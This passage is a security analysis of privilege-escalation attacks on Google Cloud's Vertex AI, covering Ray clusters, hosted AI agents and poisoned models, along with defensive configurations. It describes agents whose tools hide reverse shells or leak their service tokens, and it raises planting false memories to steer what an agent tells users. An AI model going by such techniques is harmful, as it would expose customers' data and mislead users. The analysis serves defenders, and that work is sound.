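Both permissions are in the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for people who should see the project's machine learning resources without changing them. An administrator would have had little reason to worry about giving a contractor this read-only role, but might have hesitated to grant the starting permission in the 2024 attack, which let its holder create resources.

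Suppose an auditor in the invented project with 40 buckets has the Viewer role and no storage permissions. If a team is running a Ray cluster, the auditor can open its shell and use the service agent to read and overwrite files in all 40 buckets. The cluster must already be running, because viewers can't create one. The 2024 attack didn't need an existing cluster, since the attacker's own job supplied the machine.

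Even without the token, an intruder with root access to the head node could probably read or alter other people's work, because their programs run on the same cluster. XM Cyber lists root access as part of the attack's impact but doesn't describe what the researchers could see on the node.

The researchers found that the token's OAuth scopes blocked IAM operations, so they could not use it to take over other service accounts. The scopes did allow reading and writing in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery.

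This limit helps, but it blocks only the direct route to other accounts. Someone who can overwrite files in every bucket might be able to change a script that later runs under a more powerful account. Whether that would work depends on what the customer keeps in its buckets, and XM Cyber doesn't report trying it.

### New code for an existing AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which functions, known as tools, to call to answer a request. A trip-planning agent might have one tool to search for flights and another to convert currencies. An AI agent is a customer's program, unlike a service agent, which is a Google-managed account.

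Vertex AI's hosting service for AI agents, now called Agent Runtime, was called Agent Engine at the time of these tests. Customers can build their agents with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which lets a tool contain any Python code. The developer's computer packs the agent's code into a file and uploads it to a storage bucket called the staging bucket. Agent Engine then runs the code on a Google-managed machine, by default under the project's Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

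Shparaga and Hasson assumed that the attacker could update an existing AI agent, which requires the permission aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update. They hid a reverse shell inside a currency conversion tool and updated the agent. When they sent a request that made the agent call the tool, the shell connected to them and they could take the service agent's token. An attacker could instead wait for an ordinary user to ask about exchange rates.

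The language model called a tool that it was supposed to call, and the hostile code was in that tool. The attack did not involve tricking the model, so a filter that looks for malicious prompts would have found nothing in the user's question.

The researchers found that an attacker could update an agent without access to the customer's storage. The new code has to pass through a staging bucket, but Agent Engine would accept a public bucket from any account, so the attacker could use their own. Similarly, the image in the 2024 training job attack could come from Docker Hub.

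With the service agent's token, the attacker could read files in the project's buckets. The attacker could also read all users' conversations with the project's AI agents, along with the agents' memories, which store information for later conversations. A company whose AI agent answers customers' questions may have more private information in these records than in its training data.

XM Cyber describes the danger as an attacker reading data, but the permissions it lists also allow updating conversation sessions and creating, changing and deleting memories. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a false memory and influence what an agent later tells its users. The researchers don't report testing this.

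### A deployed agent that read Google's files

Unit 42 reached the Reasoning Engine Service Agent by deploying a new AI agent instead of updating an existing one. The researchers gave their agent a tool that requested credentials from the metadata server whenever anyone called the agent. The agent returned the token in its reply, so they didn't need a reverse shell.

In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker shares a ready-made agent that looks like a helpful productivity tool, and someone at another company deploys it. The scenario closely resembles the poisoned model of 2024. In both cases the researchers did the deploying themselves, so the tests did not show that an attacker could get a victim to do it.

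The token gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer project. Unit 42's heading for this finding, "From Agent to Storage Admin", overstates it. The storage permissions in the report let the service agent list buckets and read files, whereas an administrator could also change and delete them.

The same token also gave access to restricted image repositories in a Google producer project. The researchers had seen a repository's name in the logs Google showed them during their agent's setup. Google refused them access as an ordinary user, but with the service agent's token they could download images that form the core of the hosting service. They could also list the contents of restricted repositories, which revealed many images they hadn't known about.

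Unit 42 had also downloaded internal images in 2024. The 2026 result makes it less likely that Google's earlier fixes removed this kind of access throughout Vertex AI. Google may have fixed the repositories involved in the 2024 attack but missed those in the 2026 attack, which serve a different product and were open to a different service agent.

Finally, the token gave access to storage buckets in the tenant project where the AI agent ran. The researchers found the agent's packed code there, along with a list of the software it needed and a compressed file of instructions for building its container image. The instructions named some of Google's internal projects and buckets. The researchers tried to open one of those buckets but couldn't.

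This access was narrower than in the 2024 model theft. Unit 42 describes the tenant project as dedicated to a single deployed agent, so the files concerned the researchers' own agent and Google's software for running it. Unit 42 doesn't report finding another agent's files there.

The packed code was saved in pickle, a Python format for storing program objects. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, so anyone who can replace the file before Agent Engine loads it might be able to take over the agent. Unit 42 calls this a significant concern but did not test it. The storage permissions it highlights in the customer project are read-only, and Unit 42 doesn't show that the token could write to the tenant project's buckets.

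### Two tokens with opposite limits

The Ray service agent's token had a very broad role, though its scopes blocked some of the access that role granted. The Agent Engine service agent's token had a narrower role, but its scopes covered services far outside Vertex AI. Unit 42 found that these included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit the scopes.

The table compares four actions, with *R* again standing for what the role permits and *S* for what the scopes permit.

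| Action | In *R*? | In *S*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray token: read and write files in the project's buckets | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Ray token: obtain a token for another service account | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Agent Engine token: read files in the project's buckets | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Agent Engine token: read an employee's Gmail | No | Yes | Blocked |

Unit 42 did not read anyone's email. It says that the service agent lacks the necessary permissions by default and that this is an effective barrier, but it is concerned that no other barrier remains. If someone later gives the service agent access to a company's documents, the scopes won't stop a hostile AI agent from using that access.

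This could happen innocently with Drive, because people can share a document with a service account as they would with a colleague. Google Cloud tells customers to share a Google Sheets file with Vertex AI's main service agent when a BigQuery table uses data from that file. If an employee shared a spreadsheet with the Reasoning Engine Service Agent for a similar reason, every AI agent running under that account could probably read it.

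In the blocked Ray request, by contrast, the role already includes the dangerous permission, and only the scopes prevent its use. If Google widened the scopes to support a new feature, a user with the Viewer role might be able to take over other service accounts, even if the project's role bindings stayed the same.

### Google's replies

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended". It also passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed, so this may not have been its final answer. Both attacks still worked in the default configuration when XM Cyber published them.

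The reply is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray. Anyone who can replace an AI agent's code can necessarily run code as that agent, and most hosting services work this way, but Agent Engine's default identity can read too much. With Ray, a user with permission only to list and view clusters gets full control of a machine. Google could argue that the shell is a debugging tool, but it could require a separate permission to open it, and customers who granted the Viewer role had no reason to expect that it included a shell.

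Google has treated at least one similar problem as a flaw rather than as intended behavior. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that Google patched its chatbot platform after Varonis researchers found that users with basic permissions could run code in an over-privileged environment shared by a project's chatbots.

Google responded more cooperatively to Unit 42. It revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses "resources, accounts and agents", and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with a custom service account. Google had also changed the ADK's deployment process by the time Unit 42 published, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't say whether Google made that change for security reasons.

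The researchers also asked whether an attacker could alter the production images in Google's repositories. That would have been far more serious than downloading them, because a malicious change to a shared image could have reached many customers. Google replied that the service agent can't change those images because of controls that nobody can override. Unit 42 accepts this assurance and doesn't report trying to alter an image. It also doesn't say whether Google withdrew the service agent's permission to download the images.

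Google Cloud's main list of bulletins doesn't include any of these findings. This is consistent with Google treating the access as documented behaviour that customers should configure differently, rather than as a vulnerability.

The table compares these attacks with those of 2024. "Reach" covers what the researchers read or what they found the identity could access. It excludes further steps they did not test.

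| Attack | Starting permission | Identity gained | Reach | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job, 2024 | Create custom jobs | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write the project's buckets; read its BigQuery tables; download some internal Google images | Fixes that neither side has described; later, a warning in the role list |
| Poisoned model, 2024 | Import and deploy a model, or a victim who does so | Prediction service account | Copy the project's deployed models, including adapters | Fixes that neither side has described |
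| Ray cluster, January 2026 | List and view Ray clusters, where one is running | Custom Code Service Agent | Root on the head node; read and write storage, logs and BigQuery | "Working as intended"; report passed to the product team |
| Updated AI agent, January 2026 | Update an existing AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read the project's buckets and its AI agents' conversations and memories | "Working as intended"; report passed to the product team |
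| New AI agent, March 2026 | Deploy an AI agent, or a victim who does so | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read the project's buckets; download restricted Google images; read tenant project files | Revised documentation; advice to use a custom service account; assurance that production images are safe from changes |

### What the documentation now admits

Google Cloud now explains on its access control page that a training job or deployed model acts under its own identity, so what it can reach depends on that identity's permissions, "not the permissions of the principal that created the resource". All these attacks relied on this condition. The explanation is probably part of the revision that Unit 42 mentions, since it appears under the heading "Resources, service accounts, and service agents".

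The roles listed further down the same page show how poorly its general phrase about service agents, "can include read-only access", covers these two.

| Resource in the customer project | Custom Code Service Agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files in buckets | Read, create, change and delete | Read |
| Buckets | List, create and delete | List |
| BigQuery tables | Read, create and change | No access |
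| Other service accounts | List them and obtain their tokens | No access |
| AI agents' conversations and memories | Read and change | Read and change |
| Model endpoints | Create, change and delete | Create, change and delete |
| Linked Git repositories | No access | Obtain tokens for reading them |

"Read-only" accurately describes the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's access to storage but overstates its access to BigQuery, which its role doesn't cover. The Custom Code Service Agent can do more than read, so an administrator who assumed it was also read-only might plan for a leak but not for the loss of a training set.

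The last two rows show that hosted AI agents can also put more than storage at risk. With the listed role, hostile code might be able to delete the endpoints that serve a company's models, or read source code from repositories the company has linked to Google Cloud. Neither research team reports doing these things.

Google also attaches a specific warning to each role. The one for the Reasoning Engine Service Agent says that permission to create AI agents "implies read access" to the files in the project's storage, which matches Unit 42's finding. It doesn't mention permission to update agents, which XM Cyber used to get the same access. The warning for the Custom Code Service Agent mentions permission to create custom jobs but not the two viewing permissions that let an attacker open the Ray shell. An administrator who followed both warnings by restricting who may create jobs and AI agents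 could therefore still leave two of the 2026 routes open.

The Reasoning Engine Service Agent is also easy to miss. The page's table of service agents, which gives their purposes and addresses, omits it, and its role appears only in the much longer list of predefined roles. An administrator who looks up AI agents specifically can find the account described in Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*.

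### A separate identity for each AI agent

Google now offers an alternative called Agent Identity, which gives each hosted AI agent its own identity. It isn't a direct response to the 2026 attacks, as neither team mentions it among Google's replies. Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* described the feature under the product's old name, so it existed before Google renamed the product in April 2026.

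The new identities differ from service agents in their default permissions and in where their access tokens work. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an AI agent can by default use models and reach its own logs, conversations and memories, but the customer has to grant access to other data. Its access tokens are also bound to a certificate on the machine where the agent runs, so Google rejects requests that use a copied token elsewhere.

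Binding would have stopped Unit 42's researchers from taking a token out of a chat reply and using it on their own computer. It would have done less against XM Cyber's reverse shell, because an attacker with a shell on the agent's machine can use the token there. The narrower permissions matter more in that case, because the attacker could read the conversations of the AI agent they had taken over but not every file in the project.

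Agent Identity doesn't entirely remove the confused deputy problem. If a company gives its payroll agent access to salary files, someone who can update that agent can still add code that reads the files, even without permission to open them directly. But the attacker gets only that agent's access, whereas the shared service agent would have exposed every bucket.

Google Cloud's *Agent identity overview* lists further differences. Nobody can impersonate an agent identity, so permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts would not help an attacker take one over. When an AI agent acts for a user, the audit logs name both, which makes it easier to trace who was responsible than it can be with a shared service agent.

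Separate identities also create more work. If a customer deletes an AI agent and deploys an identical replacement, the replacement gets a new identity and someone has to grant its roles again. The old role bindings stay in the project, inactive, until someone removes them.

A customer can grant a role to all the AI agents in a project at once. Google Cloud suggests doing this for routine permissions, such as writing logs, but granting access to sensitive data agent by agent. If an administrator grants storage access to the whole group instead, a hostile agent could again read everybody's files, even though each agent would still have its own name in the logs and its own bound tokens.

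An AI agent uses Agent Identity only if the customer chooses it when creating the agent. Agents set up with service accounts still run under either the Reasoning Engine Service Agent or a custom service account. Customers can also turn off token binding, though Google strongly discourages doing so.

Agent Identity also covers only part of the problem, since Google lists support for Agent Runtime, Cloud Run and Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, but not for custom training jobs or Ray clusters. Google still names the Custom Code Service Agent as the identity for Ray programs. It does not say whether a user with the Viewer role can still open a shell on a Ray cluster's head node.

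## How customers can limit what a job or model can reach

Agent Identity doesn't cover custom jobs or ordinary deployed models, so customers have to limit these in other ways. The most direct way is to replace the default identity with a custom service account, which changes what a stolen token can access. Other controls limit who can run code, how much data that code can reach, or where it can send the data.

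Customers have to find most of these controls themselves. Palo Alto Networks' 2024 advice focuses on vetting models and controlling who may deploy them, and doesn't mention replacing the default identities. Google Cloud's *Tools and inference controls*, part of a catalogue of recommended settings, had eight entries in September 2026, all about notebooks (hosted workspaces for writing and running code).

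### Attaching a custom service account

An administrator creates the account and grants it roles on the data that the job needs. In a white paper on protecting AI workloads, Google Cloud recommends a custom role for an account that only reads training data, instead of the much broader storage administrator role. The administrator also gives the user the actAs permission on the account. The user then names the account in the request that creates the job.

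For a deployed model, the user picks the account from a list in the console or names it in the deployment request. The choice applies only to that job or deployment, so the next one runs under the default identity unless the user specifies an account again.

In the training job attack, a custom account would limit the stolen token to the data that the account's roles cover. It wouldn't protect the data the job needs, so a malicious library in an honest user's script could still steal the training set or spoil the results.

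The benefit is less certain for a poisoned model, because Unit 42 didn't repeat its attack with a custom account. The container would get a token for the custom account instead of the prediction service account. A custom account normally has no roles in the tenant project, so the model shouldn't be able to list clusters there or copy other models' files.

This is uncertain for two reasons. Google Cloud says that the default account still pulls the container image, so it remains in use somewhere on Google's side, and code in the container might be able to reach the account's credentials. A container under a custom account also still has to read its own model files. Google's guide doesn't explain how, and Vertex AI may give the custom account some access in the tenant project to allow this.

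A custom account can also make a poisoned model more dangerous, because it has whatever access the customer grants it, while the prediction service account has no access to the customer project. If a model needs no outside data to make predictions, its account should have no roles on the customer's data.

### The documented limits

Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a company that deploys 35 models from one project in one region can't give each model its own account. It could split the models between two projects or let some of them share an account. Sharing does little harm if the account has no access to data. For training, it makes sense to create an account for each dataset instead of each job, so that jobs sharing an account need the same buckets.

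A custom account doesn't control data access in batch inference, in which a model processes a whole file or table of inputs at once. Vertex AI's main service agent still reads and writes the data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery. As with the compiler in Hardy's story, the user names the input and output, and a more powerful identity opens them. Google's guide doesn't specify whether Vertex AI first checks that the user has access to the data, and neither Unit 42 nor XM Cyber reports testing this. A cautious customer could withhold the permission to create batch inference jobs.

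The default account pulls the container images, so a custom account can run a job built from one of the company's private images without access to them.

To use a custom account for predictions, the customer must grant Vertex AI's main service agent the Service Account Admin role on that account, which lets the agent delete the account or change who may use it. Customers' code runs under other identities by default, so a poisoned model doesn't get this power directly, but anyone who took over the main service agent could give themselves access to the account. Training accounts in the same project don't need the grant, which is a good reason to keep them separate from prediction accounts.

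The customer can also put the account in a different project from the job, if they let the main service agent obtain tokens for it. This extra work can be worthwhile while the Custom Code Service Agent keeps its broad role, because that role lets the agent obtain tokens for other service accounts in the job's project but not for accounts in another project.

### Can a user leave the account out?

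By default, a user can leave the custom service account field blank, and the job then runs as the default agent. Withholding the actAs permission doesn't prevent this, because using the default agent doesn't require it. Optional custom accounts therefore protect a company from bad code in honest users' jobs, but not from a dishonest user.

An administrator can close this gap with an organization policy, a rule that Google Cloud checks when someone creates or changes a resource. According to Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints*, a policy can reject a custom job request if its service account field has an unacceptable value. The rule can apply to an organization, a folder or a single project, and administrators can try it in dry-run mode first.

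Google's only ready-made example for jobs restricts the machine type, so customers have to write their own rule about accounts. It should be possible to reject a job with a blank account field, because Google Cloud's *创建自定义组织政策限制条件*, the Chinese guide to policies for endpoints, has an example that rejects an endpoint with a blank encryption key. A list of approved accounts would be stricter, because it would also stop a user from attaching another powerful account on which they have actAs.

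The policy covers custom jobs, hyperparameter tuning jobs and jobs that search for a good model design. Google Cloud's *Use custom constraints with pipelines* shows that a similar rule can restrict which service account a pipeline job uses. But the list of supported training resources omits custom training pipelines, which the web console uses to start training. These pipelines create custom jobs, so the rule may apply then, but the guide doesn't cover this. An administrator should test it by starting a job from the console without specifying a service account.

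New rules also don't apply to existing resources. This matters little for training, because custom jobs have a default time limit of seven days, according to Chef, which makes software for checking cloud settings. Any job already running when a rule takes effect will normally end within a week.

A persistent resource is a group of machines, such as a Ray cluster, that stays on so that many jobs can use it. According to Google Cloud, customers can turn on a setting that makes every workload on the resource use a custom service account. If the setting is off, workloads use the Custom Code Service Agent.

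The customer must also name the account when creating a Ray cluster, and whoever creates the cluster needs actAs on that account. This would have limited XM Cyber's Ray attack. A user with the Viewer role could still open a root shell on the head node, but the token there would belong to an account the customer chose.

The switch protects only jobs that run on that resource, so a user can avoid it by submitting an ordinary job. To prevent this, an organization policy can require every custom job to use a particular persistent resource. The customer would then pay for machines that stay on between jobs. The administrator would also need to control who can create persistent resources, or someone could create one with the switch off.

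Deployed models are harder to control. As of October 2025, a policy on endpoints could not test which service account a deployed model used. A policy could test the account of a deployment resource pool, in which several models share one machine, but Google Cloud's *Share resources across deployments* warns that models in a pool "aren't isolated from each other". Pools accept only certain Google-built images, so an altered image like Unit 42's would not run there. However, hostile code in a model file might run on the same machine as the models an attacker wants to steal. Using a pool only to enforce the choice of account would not be worth the loss of isolation.

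If a user deploys a model without naming an account, the main risk is to other models' files in the tenant project, which Hadad could still partly reach in 2026.

### Narrowing the default agent's role

A customer can also reduce the default agent's permissions. An administrator can display the Custom Code Service Agent's roles in the console, remove the broad one, and either grant access only to particular buckets or grant none. A user who leaves the account field blank would then gain little or no additional access.

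This control covers more routes than an organization policy. Custom jobs, tuning jobs, training pipelines and Ray clusters all use this agent by default, so changing its role affects them all. Google Cloud says that changing the service agents' permissions doesn't affect a deployed model's prediction container. The change also may not stop a job from downloading Google's internal images, because Google controls access to them in its own projects.

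Restricting the default agent's access breaks every job that relies on the agent for data it can no longer open. If the agent keeps access to the 12 buckets that the six teams in the earlier example use, their jobs continue, but the analyst's job can still read the other teams' ten buckets. Removing all of the agent's access would leave the analyst nothing to gain from using it, but all six teams would first have to switch to custom accounts.

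An administrator who wants to narrow the agent's role in a new project first has to create the agent. Google Cloud offers a command that creates both the main service agent and the Custom Code Service Agent in advance. The command's response includes only the main one, which could make an administrator think the other is still missing.

Removing the default agent's access to data and requiring custom accounts is probably the best protection against the first attack. If a user or an overlooked training pipeline doesn't specify a custom account, the job fails instead of exposing the whole project. The access control page explains how to add roles to service agents but not which existing roles are safe to remove, so a customer should try the change in a test project.

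Even with a narrower role, a job that can write to a bucket can damage the files in it. Google Cloud's security advice for generative AI includes versioning, which keeps old copies of changed files, and retention policies, which prevent anyone from deleting or replacing a file before a set time. Neither setting prevents theft, and versioning is the weaker protection against damage because an attacker with permission to delete files can delete the old copies too.

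### Separate projects

The Custom Code Service Agent's default role covers only one project, so customers can keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach by storing it in a different project from the one where they train models.

Using separate projects also limits model theft. Under the conditions Unit 42 tested, a poisoned model in a test project could copy only what the company has deployed from that project. Palo Alto Networks similarly recommends separating test and production environments so that nobody runs an unvetted model in the same environment as important ones.

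Testing models in a separate project works only if that project contains nothing valuable. Data scientists often want to test on real data, and a full copy of the production tables would be as exposed as the original. A poisoned model can also pass its tests and move to production. Vertex AI can copy models between projects, and the copy would include the malicious code.

Google Cloud also suggests separate projects for different teams or departments. This is a better defence against the first attack than separating test from production, because the analyst's colleagues may all be working on tests. But more projects mean more role bindings to maintain, and people tend to grant access across projects to share things. Granting that access to a custom account that only the relevant jobs use is safer than granting it to the shared agent.

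### The analyst's reach under three set-ups

Suppose the analyst in the 40-bucket example submits a job that has to read the sales bucket and save a model to another.

In the first set-up, the job uses the default agent with its usual role. In the second, it uses a custom account that can read the sales bucket and add files to the results bucket. In the third, the company moves those two buckets into a new project and leaves behind the other 38 buckets and all the BigQuery tables. The job still uses a default agent, but it is the new project's.

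| Set-up | Buckets the job can read | Buckets it can write to | BigQuery tables it can read | Buckets it can read if the analyst names no account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 40 | All | 40 |
| Custom service account | 1 | 1 | None | 40, unless a policy rejects the job |
| Separate project | 2 | 2 | None | 2 |

Through the job, the analyst can read 39 extra buckets in the first set-up, none in the second and one in the third. The custom account limits the job most, but only while the analyst cooperates or the company enforces its use. The separate project is a little looser, and the job could still delete the sales figures. However, the analyst can't undo that limit by leaving a field blank.

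A job that runs under a custom account in the separate project can read only one bucket. If someone forgets to specify the account, the job can read two buckets instead of 40. These numbers assume that nobody has given the new project's agent access to data in the old project.

### Who may create jobs and deploy models

Restricting permissions stops an insider at the first step. Palo Alto Networks argues that very few people should be able to deploy models without strict oversight in a project that contains sensitive or production models. The same applies to creating training jobs, though other permissions matter besides aiplatform.customJobs.create.

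| Permissions (each begins with "aiplatform.") | What they can lead to |
|---|---|
| customJobs.create, hyperparameterTuningJobs.create, trainingPipelines.create | Code running as the Custom Code Service Agent |
| persistentResources.get and persistentResources.list | A root shell on a Ray cluster, by default with the same agent's token |
| models.upload and endpoints.deploy | Code running as the prediction service account |
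| reasoningEngines.create, reasoningEngines.update | Code running as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent |

If an administrator removes only a user's permission to create custom jobs, the user may still be able to run the same code through a tuning job. Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to check who has the Viewer role and to limit its persistent resource permissions to people who need access to the machines. A customer could replace the Viewer role with a custom role that omits those permissions.

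For data scientists who need to run training jobs, a company can replace direct permission with an automated system that runs their submitted code only after a colleague has reviewed it. This makes hostile code harder to slip in, but it also makes the system's own account a more attractive target and slows down small experiments.

Permissions do little against an outsider's poisoned model. Letting fewer people deploy models makes it less likely that someone will deploy a poisoned one by mistake, but someone still has to judge whether each model is safe.

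### Checking images and model files

A check before import could stop the model theft before the hostile code runs, if the check covers both the container image and the model file.

The company should also deploy exactly what it checked. An image's version label can later point to different contents, so reviewers should approve the image by its digest instead and copy it into the company's own registry. For training jobs, an organization policy can restrict the image's address, the start command and the locations of Python packages.

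A company can refuse model files in formats that can run code when loaded, such as pickle, and accept formats that store only the weights. This is more reliable than searching a pickle file for suspicious instructions, which an attacker can disguise. It doesn't work for every model, since some need their own code to prepare inputs or produce answers.

Reviewers can also run the model in an isolated project and watch what it does. An unexpected outgoing connection, or a token request from a model that needs no outside data, would be a good reason to reject it. A clean trial is only moderate evidence that a model is safe, because hostile code can delay its attack. After a two-day trial, for example, it might open a reverse shell on the third day.

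### Service perimeters

Google's VPC Service Controls let a customer draw a perimeter around projects and restrict the data that crosses it. They can block the outgoing connection that the reverse shells needed in both of Unit 42's 2024 attacks.

Google Cloud says the Google-managed environment behind Vertex AI normally has internet access, but Google blocks that access by default inside a perimeter. A customer whose jobs need the internet must send the traffic through a proxy server in its own network. The proxy should allow only approved addresses, because the reverse shell may work again if the proxy accepts any destination.

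A perimeter can also make a stolen token less useful outside it, because the protected services reject most outside requests. Google recommends including every service that the perimeter can protect. If a customer includes only Vertex AI, an attacker might still be able to use the token to read Cloud Storage from another computer.

When a job connects to the customer's network through peering, a direct link between two private networks, Google's side of the link has its own route to the internet. To remove that route, the customer must also turn on VPC Service Controls for the peering.

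The perimeter doesn't prevent the privilege escalation. If the analyst's job runs inside a perimeter under the default agent, it can still copy the payroll files into the sales bucket, where the analyst can open them with ordinary read access. This works because no data leaves the perimeter. An insider could also use a poisoned model to return stolen files in its predictions, just as Unit 42's AI agent later returned a token in its reply. A perimeter therefore protects much better against outsiders than against staff.

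It also interferes with normal work. Pipelines can't install packages from Python's public package index, so teams have to build them into an image or keep copies in a private repository. One-click public deployment from Model Garden doesn't work. Customers also can't log their deployed models' requests and responses, and those logs could help them investigate an attack.

It is best to create the perimeter before anything else. If a customer adds a project to it later, attempts to deploy models to the project's existing endpoints fail. More seriously, any AI agents the customer has already deployed stay outside the perimeter's protection and keep their internet access.

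### What the audit logs show

Customers can use audit logs to detect an attack while the attacker is still copying data, but the logs don't stop it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, the platform always writes some entries but writes others only after the customer enables them.

| Activity | In the customer's logs? |
|---|---|
| A user creates a custom job | Always |
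| A user imports or deploys a model | Always |
| A service agent reads a BigQuery table | Always |
| A service agent reads files in a bucket | Only if the customer enables it |
| Someone looks up the project's endpoints | Only if the customer enables it |
| A job downloads Google's internal images | No |
| A poisoned model copies images or model files in the tenant project | No |

With the default settings, a customer could see that the analyst created a job and that the service agent then read the BigQuery tables. The same job could copy all 40 buckets without leaving a record of the reads. Enabling storage logs would record them, but a training job may read millions of files, and Google warns that these logs can push a project over its logging allotment.

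Google Cloud recommends watching for service accounts that list a project's buckets. Listing is a useful sign of an attack because a training script usually contains the name of the bucket it needs, while an attacker has to search for buckets. Log entries can also include the caller's network address, although Google sometimes redacts it. If the service agent's requests start coming from outside Google's network, someone may have copied its token.

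Custom accounts make unusual reads easier to spot. The default agent in the example normally reads the 12 buckets that the six teams use, so an alert for unfamiliar buckets would fire if a job opened any of the other 28. It would not fire if a thief took data only from the ten of those 12 that belong to other teams. A custom account for the sales data normally reads one bucket, so a request for any other bucket would stand out.

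The customer should keep copies of the logs in a different project, where a hostile job under the default agent can't erase them.

It is less clear whether audit logs cover the 2026 attacks. Google's list of audited operations doesn't include viewing a Ray cluster or updating an AI agent, but the list may be incomplete. Customers who use these services can check by performing both actions and looking for log entries. For hosted AI agents, Shparaga and Hasson recommend Google's Agent Engine Threat Detection.

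The largest gap is the tenant project, because a customer's project contains audit logs only for resources directly inside it. In the model theft, the customer would see a data scientist import and deploy a model, which looks like ordinary work, but would not see the poisoned model list the Kubernetes clusters, download the other models' images or copy their files from Google's buckets. Google may have records of those actions, but the customer would have to suspect something before asking for them.

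With a perimeter and a proxy, the container's internet traffic has to pass through the customer's own network, where the proxy can record where the traffic goes and how much data is sent. The customer could easily notice a fraud-detection model suddenly sending several gigabytes to an unknown address, but still couldn't see which files it had read.
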